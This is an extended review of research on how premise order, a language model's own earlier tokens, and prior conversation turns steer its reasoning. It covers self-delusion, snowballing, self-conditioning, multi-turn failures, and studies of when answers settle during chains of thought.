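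*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that models did best when the premises appeared in the order the solution uses them, and that performance fell by more than 30% when the problem required reading back and forth. The effect also appeared on R-GSM, a benchmark of mathematical problems built for the study. People prefer the same order, but the order affects them much less. The models tested date from early 2024 or before.

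Moving a premise toward the start helps if the solution needs it early and hurts if the solution needs it late, so neither primacy nor recency describes this effect well. The researchers list the architecture, the training objective and the training text as possible causes and leave the question open. The causal mask is one plausible explanation. When the rule about the match comes after the premise about the rain, the rule's vectors can already encode the conclusion that the match is off, and the rule about the café can build on that. In the reverse order, the model can't draw these conclusions as it reads each premise and has to draw them at the end of the prompt or in its chain of thought.

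### Length, the place of the question and the strength of the model

Order often has a larger effect when the material is longer, but length is hard to separate from difficulty. Ok and Lee found that order changed scores by 6 to 7 points in the two tests with passages of about 70 tokens, and by 21 to 25 points in the two with passages of about 195 and 305 tokens. In one of the tests with short passages, however, models scored 87% even with the passage in the worse position, so they could answer most questions without it. The gap was also smaller for the 305-token passages than for the 195-token ones. In the lists of Lin and colleagues, the number of competing candidates mattered much more than the number of tokens.

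Putting the question after the documents lets the model draw on all of them as it processes the question, but putting it first lets the model pick out relevant details as it reads. Ok and Lee's results favour putting the question last for multiple-choice tests with small models. They do not cover open questions about long documents, where knowing the question in advance might help more.

The position of the correct option also mattered in the multiple-choice tests. Moving the passage to the end lowered scores by 22.4 points when the correct option was the first of four, but by only 9.9 when it was the last. Ok and Lee suggest that the last option benefits from being close to the passage. A model that tends to guess the last option when it lacks evidence would produce the same pattern, because those guesses would be right whenever the last option was correct.

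When new results keep arriving, as in the newsvendor problem, language models tend to favour the latest item. Networks did the same in a memory task by Salvatore and colleagues that required them to recall only the end of a list. Favouring the latest item is wrong in the newsvendor problem but right in many real tasks, such as those where a new price usually replaces the old one.

Stronger models usually react less to position, and some favour the opposite position from weaker models. On MMLU, larger models changed a smaller share of their answers when Cobbina and Zhou moved the examples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, moving the examples from the start of the prompt to the end cut the share of improved answers from 42.0% to 11% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

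Even a strong model can have difficulty with long lists. GPT-5.4 identified the correct diagnosis 98.5% of the time among 5 candidates, 77.5% among 160 and 49.0% among 640. This decline alone does not show whether the model favoured early candidates, because accuracy would fall in the same way if it missed the correct diagnosis equally often in every part of the list.

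## How a model's own earlier words steer what follows

A language model predicts each word from the text before it, which includes both the user's words and its own. A word it sampled partly by chance can therefore shape every later prediction, just as information from the user would.

### A chance opening that counts as evidence

Suppose a user asks why a program keeps crashing, and two explanations fit the description: a full disk (A) and a memory leak (B). The model's predictions give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. A reply that goes on to explain B opens with the word "Memory" with probability 0.9. A reply that goes on to explain A does so with probability 0.2, perhaps to rule memory out first. The model therefore opens with "Memory" in 48% of runs (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2). After that opening, Bayes' rule gives

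P(B | "Memory") = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

Nobody has examined the computer in the meantime. B rose from 0.4 to 0.75 only because the software happened to draw that word.

With any other opening, the probability of B falls to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.077. The average over the two cases is 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.077, or 0.4, the same as at the start, but in each run the probability depends on the opening. A second word with the same two probabilities would raise B from 0.75 to 0.93. If the probabilities of later words also keep differing between the two explanations, about 40% of replies end up committed to B and 60% to A, and hardly any stay near the original odds.

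The model has to commit to one explanation to some extent, because a reply that switched explanations at every word would make no sense. But the reader then sees a confident diagnosis that the model in effect chose at random. The arithmetic applies to any model whose predictions match a mixture of two kinds of reply, even though a real network doesn't store two labelled explanations.

### Why a choice is not an observation

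Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this problem self-delusion and explain it with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show the choice and the result but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts these games perfectly. Before the choice, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize, because the expert would not have opened box 1 otherwise. When the model plays by itself, it samples a box from its own predictions. If it samples box 1, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2. It would be just as certain if it sampled box 2.

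The error comes from a single factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice and o the content of the opened box. For someone watching the expert, the right calculation is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

For a player who chose without knowing θ, it is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks the choice as an intervention, meaning that the player made it rather than observed it. The factor P(a | θ) disappears because the choice did not depend on the prize. In the crash example, leaving out that factor keeps B at 0.4 after the word "Memory". The player learns nothing from the choice itself, but it can still learn from the content of the box, which is an effect of that choice.

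When an engineer writes the word "Memory", it is evidence, because engineers usually check before they write. A model trained on such text learns to treat the word as evidence, which is correct for engineers' writing, but it applies the same rule to its own writing, where it has checked nothing.

Ortega and colleagues also identify cases in which no delusion arises. If the model knows everything the expert knew, both calculations give the same result. A crash report with a full error log would come close to this. Conditioning on the choice is also correct if the choice itself determines the answer. A novelist who writes that the box held a frog has settled what was in the box, so a model writing fiction should treat its earlier sentences as true.

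The argument applies most directly to a model trained only to predict text. Developers also train chatbots on the results of their own answers, which could teach them to check or discount what they have written. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of the problem remains.

### Exposure bias, snowballing and self-conditioning

A related problem has an older name, exposure bias. In standard training, a model predicts each token from a prefix that a person wrote, even if its own previous prediction was wrong. In use, it continues from its own output, so a mistake can lead to a prefix unlike anything in the training text, which makes further mistakes more likely. A model that predicted perfectly after every possible prefix would have no exposure bias, but it could still suffer from self-delusion.

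Hallucination snowballing occurs when a model makes a false claim and then makes more false claims to support it, including some that it would reject if they were presented separately. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime and the model answers "Yes." The most natural continuation is a justification, such as a claim that 91 is divisible only by 1 and itself. The same model might correctly answer 91 if asked to multiply 7 by 13.

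Testing whether past errors cause new ones requires changing the errors while keeping the task the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

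Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The error rate rose as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. Long tasks would eventually fail even at a constant error rate, because a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.99, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps.

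Longer prompts could explain this rise, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which points to an effect of length. Accuracy at that turn fell further as the share of errors grew. Because the length stayed the same, the errors must have caused the additional drop. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

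Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled record with more errors. As in the crash example, there are two hypotheses, but here A is a careful author and B is a careless one, and each visible mistake makes B more probable. The models may also have treated the faulty turns as worked examples of a slightly different task.

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In this task, a reasoning model can start each turn afresh and look the number up again. This result may not carry over to problems where mistakes are harder to check.

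On harder questions, models often repeat specific mistakes already in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, after placing wrong answers in the conversation, some in the user's turns and others in the model's own. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of these answers. With four options and one wrong answer in the conversation, about a third of wrong choices would match it by chance. Some of the matches could be wrong options that the model tended to choose anyway, but the effect also appeared with mistakes it would seldom have made unprompted. The models became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

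Recognising a mistake does not reliably remove its influence. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a failed draft for the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The analysis covered only runs in which the model said the draft was wrong, yet the new attempts generally still resembled the draft in structure. Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B did much worse.

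### The first step of a chain of thought

A model can reconsider its first idea during a chain of thought, so a bad start could matter less. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, using 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They had two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, each write 64 chains per problem. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach.

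They then cut each chain after the first step and made the model answer at once. They excluded problems that a model always or never solved, and compared this early answer with the final one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the final answer was right about 40 percentage points less often when the early answer was wrong, and the correlation between the two was 0.60. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

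Differences in problem difficulty could produce such a gap even if the first step had no influence. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and its first and final answers are otherwise unrelated. If we pool equal numbers of chains from both problems, the final answer is right 82% of the time after a right first answer and 18% of the time after a wrong one. The 64-point gap reflects only which problem the model was working on.

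Liao and colleagues limited this problem by sorting the questions into three groups by difficulty. In the hardest group, where the model solved each question at most 33% of the time, the gap was 43 points. Difficulty can explain at most 33 of those points, because if the first answer made no difference, accuracy after either kind of first answer would be an average of values between 0% and 33%. The rest of the gap is evidence that the first step influences later steps, which it can do only through its text.

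The 40-point gap still overstates any damage done by a wrong first step, because it includes the benefit of a right one, which completes most of the reasoning. The definition of a step may also inflate the gap. A chain that never contains "Alternatively" has only one step, so its early and final answers will nearly always agree.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues took the closing summary of a successful chain and removed the sentences that stated the result. In one of two versions, they also changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. They placed each version at the start of a new chain, added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

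| Model | Accuracy after the correct text | Accuracy after the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

This is a causal test, since only the number changed. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have mostly adopted whichever answer was in the text, and wrote only about 1,000 more tokens whether that answer was right or wrong. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 and depended less on the text, so it often abandoned correct answers as well as wrong ones. But a finished solution is much more persuasive than a normal first step, and the baseline again includes the benefit of seeing a correct solution.

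For a baseline without that benefit, the researchers built LaBoR, a benchmark that compares a wrong first step with no first step. They had the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write first steps for about 100 competition problems and kept those that led to a wrong early answer. They then discarded any step from which either that model or the 14-billion-parameter version recovered. This left 53 problems, each with one wrong first step, averaging about 1,355 tokens.

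Seven of the eight open reasoning models tested on LaBoR did worse with the faulty first step, by 3.7 to 11.4 points. The eighth and best, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 47.2% and was unaffected. These drops are far smaller than 40 points, even though the selection favoured steps that are hard to recover from. On 53 problems, they amount to about two to six answers. The problems were so hard that the models had little accuracy to lose, and most of the models were given first steps written by a different model. LaBoR could therefore understate the harm that a model's own bad start does on easier problems.

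The tests on closed models such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not show the same pattern. Their developers don't let users insert text into the chain of thought, so the faulty step had to go into the user's message, where a model may treat it as someone else's attempt.

### Continuing from a failed opening

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used shorter openings that the models had written themselves. Distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered each AIME 2024 question 32 times. For each model, the researchers picked ten questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and kept the first 15% of one wrong answer to each. The model then continued from each opening 16 times. Its accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when it started the same questions from scratch. The researchers call this the "prefix dominance trap".

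The comparison is fair because the questions are the same and the baseline has no opening. It doesn't require the opening to contain an error, so some openings may have been sound, with the mistake coming later. In that case, the average understates the effect of the bad ones. But with only ten openings per model, one or two hopeless ones could account for much of the drop.

Early text makes some runs better and others worse, but it does not lower accuracy overall because, as in the crash example, the average over all openings has to equal the model's normal accuracy. Suppose a model normally solves a question 60% of the time, and openings from its failed answers lead to success 40% of the time. Openings from its successful answers must then lead to success about 73% of the time, because 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 73% is about 60%. This difference between openings is why it can help to discard weak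 ones or to let parallel attempts exchange their findings.

Most of the models in these experiments are small open ones from 2025. Only the largest model in LaBoR recovered, but one model's results on 53 problems are not enough to show that stronger models generally do. GPT-OSS-20B's poor recovery in *Contextual Drag* shows that self-checking does not always help.

### A first word that sets the style of reasoning

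Even one token can matter if it indicates what kind of text the model is writing. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) forced small reasoning models to start their chains of thought with particular words. With "Okay" or "Alright", the models wrote long chains that checked and revised earlier steps, and they did better on mathematics tests. With "To", they tended to go straight from one step to the next.

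The better style depended on the question. The models tended to reason at length by default when asked for a country's capital, but did better with the shorter style. For sums in an unusual number system, such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (which is 12), they usually answered directly, and an opening like "Okay" improved accuracy by up to 60%.

The likely reason is the training text. DeepSeek trained these smaller models on a mixture of outputs from two larger models, one that writes direct solutions and one that backtracks. "Okay" is more common in the backtracking model's outputs, so, like "Memory" in the crash example, it makes one kind of continuation more probable even though it contains no information about the question.

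Nguyen and colleagues also studied how training strengthens such commitments. They trained two very small models to find a variable's value by following a chain of equations. The chain split into branches at the first equation, only one branch led to the target, and the worked solutions took the right branch without saying why. As training continued, the models became very confident about their first choice, whether it was right or wrong. Success on a single attempt improved, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts rose at first and then fell.

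This decline did not occur when the worked solutions started from the target, which left no branch to choose, or when they gave a short reason for the choice of branch. Another experiment mixed solutions in plain English and program code. When each training problem appeared in only one form, the model strongly favored one form for each new problem. When each problem appeared in both, the model divided its probability more evenly between them, although the overall mixture was the same. How strongly an opening commits a model therefore depends in part on whether its training text showed alternative solutions to the same problem.

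### Answers given too early in a conversation

In a conversation, a model may have to reply before it has all the information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) studied this by splitting complete requests into pieces. One example asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time. A model that answers the first message with a figure has to make up the missing numbers.

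The study used 600 requests in six areas, including programming, arithmetic and summaries, and split each one into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the complete request at once. When the pieces arrived together as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their performance on the complete requests, so the rewording introduced by splitting them explains little of the loss.

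Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and found that the models had become much less consistent, not simply less able. The score at the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same request could succeed in one run and fail in another, as one would expect if the outcome depends on early guesses.

They found several behaviors that contribute to the problem. The models offered complete answers too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on those answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and wrote long replies that contained further assumptions. Performance dropped about as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others.

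Always picking the most probable token, which removes randomness from the choice, reduced the spread between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the request was complete. When the request was split across several turns, the spread stayed at about 30 points, even when both the model and the simulated user chose tokens this way. In practice the software still produces small differences between runs, and these can grow over several turns.

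The clearest sign that the earlier conversation itself does harm comes from a version in which the user repeated all the pieces in one last message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in this version, compared with 59.1 in the ordinary split conversation and 90.9 when the same list was the only message. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 66.5, 50.4 and 84.4. The list held all the necessary information with or without a conversation before it, and the additional attempt should, if anything, have helped. The difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies.

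### Unclear requests or the model's own replies

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that a model's early guess is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones, not a sign that the model is simply unreliable. In their view, the model fails because it misunderstands what this particular user means and falls back on what an average user would want.

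They also point out that the simulated users, oddly, don't object when the model invents a detail and just supply the next piece. In ordinary conversation, someone who adds a detail without complaint has usually accepted the rest. If a model takes the lack of objection as agreement, it is learning from the effect of its reply rather than from the reply itself. Ortega and colleagues' analysis allows this, but the inference is wrong here because the simulated user wouldn't have objected in any case.

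Liu and colleagues put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the model that answers. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, using rules distilled from pairs of failed conversations and successful single prompts. They tested this on four of the original tasks, with the pieces of each task in a more natural order.

| Model | Complete request | Split request | Split request, rewritten |
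|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with a complete request, but the model's four task scores average 91.1.) The problem therefore still affected newer models in early 2026, and rewriting recovered more than half of the loss in each.

The gain could come from clearer wording, from the removal of the model's earlier replies, or from both, so it does not establish that misunderstood intent is the cause. The mediator's output replaces the whole conversation, so the answering model no longer receives those replies. One of the mediator's rules was to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses.

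Liu and colleagues also overstate their theoretical argument that a larger model can't solve the problem because the user has left out necessary information. That information is missing in the first turns, but the user has supplied all of it by the end of these conversations, and models do well when they get the same pieces as a list. If it were still missing, the mediator could hardly have gained 20 points by rewriting the conversation.

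Of two simpler remedies tested on GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation raised the average from 53.6 to only 54.7, and a memory system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Forgotten details are therefore probably not the main problem. However, a plain summary may keep the model's wrong assumptions along with the facts, so its failure fits either explanation.

### Removing the model's earlier turns

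A more direct test is to remove the model's replies and leave the user's messages unchanged. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each reply in the split arithmetic problems with a neutral placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered. The user's fragments were worded exactly as before, so the earlier replies must cause some of the loss. The fragments themselves probably cause some of it too, since the recovery was only partial.

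In one inspected case, the model invented a detail in an early turn and carried it through to a wrong final answer. In another, a faulty argument persisted for several turns until the model concluded that the problem had no solution.

Huang and colleagues then turned to real conversations, where, unlike in split arithmetic problems, about 36% of the users' later messages could stand alone. The researchers had four models answer every user message after the first, with either the full history or a reduced version of it, and used GPT-5 to judge which answer was better. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often led to better answers than the full text. The last exchange alone was often as good as the whole history. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot.

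They also counted replies that wrongly carried something over from an earlier one. For example, a user asks for code that groups data with one method, then asks for a different method, and the new code keeps a setting that applied only to the first. A language model judge found such problems in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), affecting 39.3% of the conversations. The most common problem was that the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier answer when the user had asked for something else.

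The length of a conversation could itself cause such errors. To test this, Huang and colleagues took the 96 replies with the three most common problems, replaced all earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 reply again. The judge found none of the problems in the new replies. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the result is less striking than it looks because a model can't carry over a false fact that has been removed, and some of the problems might have disappeared on a second try even with the original history. Generating the 96 replies again with that history would have shown how many.

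A record of a mistake can make a model more likely to repeat it, but deleting earlier turns is riskier for an agent, a model that takes actions such as editing files or sending messages. If an agent has overwritten the wrong file, removing that step from the record does not restore the file. The agent no longer knows what happened and may have lost its only warning against doing it again. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this objection and describes an earlier experiment in which agents retried a task after the failed step had been removed from their history. They repeated the failed action more often than when the history kept some record of the failure, and they did not complete more tasks.

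Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to remove only the faulty part. Their method, Loci, treats each turn as a constraint on what the user might want. Suppose someone booking a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the model records "before 6 p.m." It proposes an afternoon flight, and the user rejects it. Loci then assigns a probability to every remaining flight, including those that the recorded constraints exclude. The score of a constraint is the total probability of the flights it rules out:

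cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) × [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants flight x, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if constraint i allows it and 0 if not. If the flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 0.7, the faulty constraint scores 0.7. The system deletes a constraint with a very high score, asks the user about one with a moderate score and keeps the rest.

In conversations where misunderstandings arose naturally, this reduced the average number of extra turns needed after a failure by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative. Loci does what Ortega and colleagues recommend by treating the model's own interpretation as a guess that the user's reaction can overturn. It needs a list of possible goals and a user who answers its questions correctly, so it suits flight bookings better than open-ended requests for advice.

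## When the answer is settled, and whether more reasoning changes it

Liao and colleagues interrupted each chain of thought once, after its first step. Other researchers interrupt the chain at many points and make the model answer at each one, to find out when the answer stops changing.

### Interrupting a chain of thought

In a method called forced answering, researchers first let the model write a complete chain of thought. They then have it answer again with none of that reasoning, with only the first sentence, with the first two, and so on. Each time, they add the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes next.

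In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems, writing a search query and choosing a software tool. They treated an answer as settled after its last change. The table gives the percentage of chains in which the forced answer never changed from the model's immediate answer.

| Model | Multiple choice | Mathematics | Search query | Tool choice |
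|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 19.4 | 53.5 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5 | 20.8 | 60.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.4 | 18.2 | 68.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9 | 31.2 | 60.1 | 99.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 56.1 | 9.9 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 50.3 | 8.0 | 88.4 | 93.0 |

Datta and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases. That average combines tasks with very different rates, about 81% for the mathematics problems and 2% for the tool choices. The average also seems to depend on a smoothing step that counts a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences. Without smoothing, the table implies about 37% if every question counts equally. Smoothing removes brief flips, but it also removes any real change in the last few sentences, because too few sentences remain for the new answer to count.

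When its answer changed during a chain, Qwen3-4B wrote on average about another 760 tokens after the last change. On harder tests, including AIME 2026, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after that point.

An answer that never changes may have been correct from the start, so it isn't necessarily a sign of harmful persistence. Datta and colleagues compared each forced answer with the model's final answer, not with the correct answer, so their figures don't show how often an early mistake survived.

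Another, more basic weakness of forced answering is that an interrupted model may answer differently from one that can continue. Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24 and has just written that 17 × 20 is 340. If interrupted, it might answer 340, but if it continued, it would add 68 and reach 408. The method can also miss changes in confidence. If the probability of option B falls from 90% to 51%, the forced answer is still B, although the model is now much closer to choosing something else.

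The alternative is to let the model finish from each intermediate point in its reasoning and collect the resulting answers, as *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) does. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* measures how much each part of a chain raises the chance of a correct answer. These methods test more directly whether an early idea persists, but they need many more tokens.

Forced answering is the right test for anyone who wants to save tokens by stopping early, because stopping early also interrupts the model. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier on Qwen3-4B's internal vectors to predict whether the current forced answer matched the final one. Stopping when it predicted a match saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Cutting the reasoning short without such a signal works only near the end. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), keeping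 the first three quarters of each chain barely reduced accuracy, but keeping only the first quarter lost more than half of the correct solutions.

### A sudden rise in confidence

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) define commitment by the model's confidence. After each sentence of reasoning, they force an answer and record the probability of its most likely first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this probability most.

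The two definitions can pick out different sentences in the same chain. In this invented example, the answer changes for the last time at sentence 2, but the largest rise in confidence comes at sentence 4.

| Sentences read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Confidence | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. The position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's chains, but after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B's.

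In GPT-OSS-20B's chains for one of the mathematics sets, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This is better evidence of a sudden change than the existence of a largest rise, which every chain has. But Scalena and colleagues kept only chains in which the model was wrong without reasoning and its confidence in the correct answer rose by at least 0.5. This excludes questions that a model can answer immediately, which probably make up much of the "never changed" group in Datta and colleagues' results. It also excludes chains in which reasoning moved the model away from the correct answer.

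Before the boundary, some chains passed through other answers in which the model was fairly confident, with an average probability of 0.69. When GPT-OSS-20B answered the same mathematics problem twice, typically 71% of the temporary answers found in either chain appeared in both. If these answers depended mainly on how each chain happened to begin, they should have varied more, so they seem to come from the problem itself.

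Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning chains for AIME 2025 problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

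This comparison is uneven, however, because the researchers deleted everything after the boundary in the first condition, leaving the model with only a damaged derivation, while in the second it had both the intact derivation and the damaged text. Changing half of the later numbers also altered 28% of the answers, so the later text can affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues warn that forced answering pushes a model to commit, and that the later text may have functions their method doesn't measure.

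After the boundary, sentences often express hesitation or announce another check, but the forced answer stays the same. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models with 32 billion parameters. About 87% of their chains contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per chain. A "wait" in the text is therefore weak evidence that the answer could still change.

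### Late gains and failed chains

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied accuracy instead of stability. They tested three Qwen3 models and the two GPT-OSS models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and the 12,032 of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question. They cut each chain of reasoning at every tenth of its length and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer option.

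Accuracy rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with the full chain on GPQA Diamond, and from 40–50% to 61–79% on MMLU-Pro. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the chain. This can be consistent with the idea that models decide early if the answer never changes on about half of the questions and changes late on many of the others. Datta and colleagues made their multiple-choice questions easier by keeping only three wrong options.

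The content of the reasoning produced most of these gains. The full chains raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. The same number of random tokens changed it by no more than about 4 points, and a chain written for another question raised it by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it by as much as 18. The original tokens in shuffled order raised it by up to 11 points.

More reasoning didn't always help. Between 7% and 11% of answers on GPQA Diamond, and 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro, were right without reasoning but wrong with the full chain. The models also became more confident as they reasoned, whether they were right or wrong.

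The format researchers use to force an answer can make a model appear to change its answer late in the chain. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell sharply over the last tenth of the chain because 27% of its chains contained a formatting command for the final answer, which made the model more likely to pick option A.

Ballon and colleagues then tested whether a stronger model could correct a weaker model's failed reasoning. They gave the stronger model partial chains that had led the weaker one to a wrong forced answer. The stronger model often repeated that answer when it had to answer immediately, but it often recovered from the mistake when it could continue reasoning first.

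Forced answering can therefore make the effect of a bad opening look more permanent than it is. The rate of repeated answers also overstates the chain's influence, because the stronger model might have chosen some of the same wrong options without seeing the chain. The inserted mistakes came from another model but were presented as the stronger model's own reasoning, and a model may find mistakes it actually made harder to notice.

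### Early and late signs of failure

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain a model was about each next token, for example by the gap between the two most probable tokens. They didn't use forced answers or internal vectors. They used a simple classifier to predict from the average and peak uncertainty whether the final answer would be wrong, then compared its predictions from the first 128 to 2,048 tokens with those from the whole chain.

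Thoria and colleagues call failures committed if some opening section of the reasoning chain predicts failure better than the whole chain does. The commitment point is the end of the opening section that predicts best. If the whole chain predicts best, they call the pattern persistent uncertainty. They classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and test as committed and nine as persistent uncertainty. GPT-OSS-20B appeared in both groups, depending on the test.

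This commitment point marks where uncertainty is most informative across many questions, not when a particular answer became fixed. The evidence for two separate kinds of failure is also weak. Thoria and colleagues classified cases as committed because an early section predicted better. Their report that an early section predicted better in all 14 committed cases, with a very small p-value, therefore follows from the definition. The average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and choosing the best of several sections inflates that figure.

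They also argue that a committed model tends to give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between repeated answers would be misleading. But in their own test, agreement among 15 answers predicted failure much better than uncertainty within one chain did (about 0.78 against 0.42). This held in all three cases they examined, including the one they had classed as committed.

### A first guess that prolongs the reasoning

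An early guess can also affect the reasoning without determining the final answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, collected 64 immediate answers to each question by making the model skip its reasoning. They measured how far these guesses were from the answer the model reached after reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's immediate guess for the number of times the letter r appears in "strawberry" was 2. When the model reasoned, it reached 3 but then kept rechecking.

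Dang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on letter counting, logic questions and AIME problems. In the main results, reasoning chains were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the immediate guess was further from the reasoned answer. The internal vectors at the question's positions also correlated strongly with the immediate guesses, which supports the view that the network forms a guess while it processes the question.

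Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer chains. Dang and colleagues counter that the models needed about as many tokens to reach their first answer in both groups, and the difference in length came afterwards. This is reasonable evidence for letter counting but weaker for AIME, where nearly all the guesses were wrong. The AIME guesses are measured by their numerical distance from the answer, which tends to be larger when the answer is a large number.

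In one experiment, researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model had reached an answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy either rose or hardly changed. But without the question, the model has less to check its answer against, so it might write less even if its first guess had no influence on the later reasoning.

In their best test, they changed the model's guesses by training it on statements that gave wrong letter counts for words it had guessed well and correct counts for words it had guessed badly. They trained control models on similar statements about other words.

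| Training | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong counts for the tested words | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Wrong counts for other words | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Correct counts for the tested words | 412.1 | 76.6% |
| Correct counts for other words | 600.8 | 67.0% |

A wrong guess made the reasoning chains 28% longer and lowered accuracy by 6 points. The model still got 83% of these questions right, so its reasoning usually corrected the guess. The test covered only one small model and one task, letter counting.

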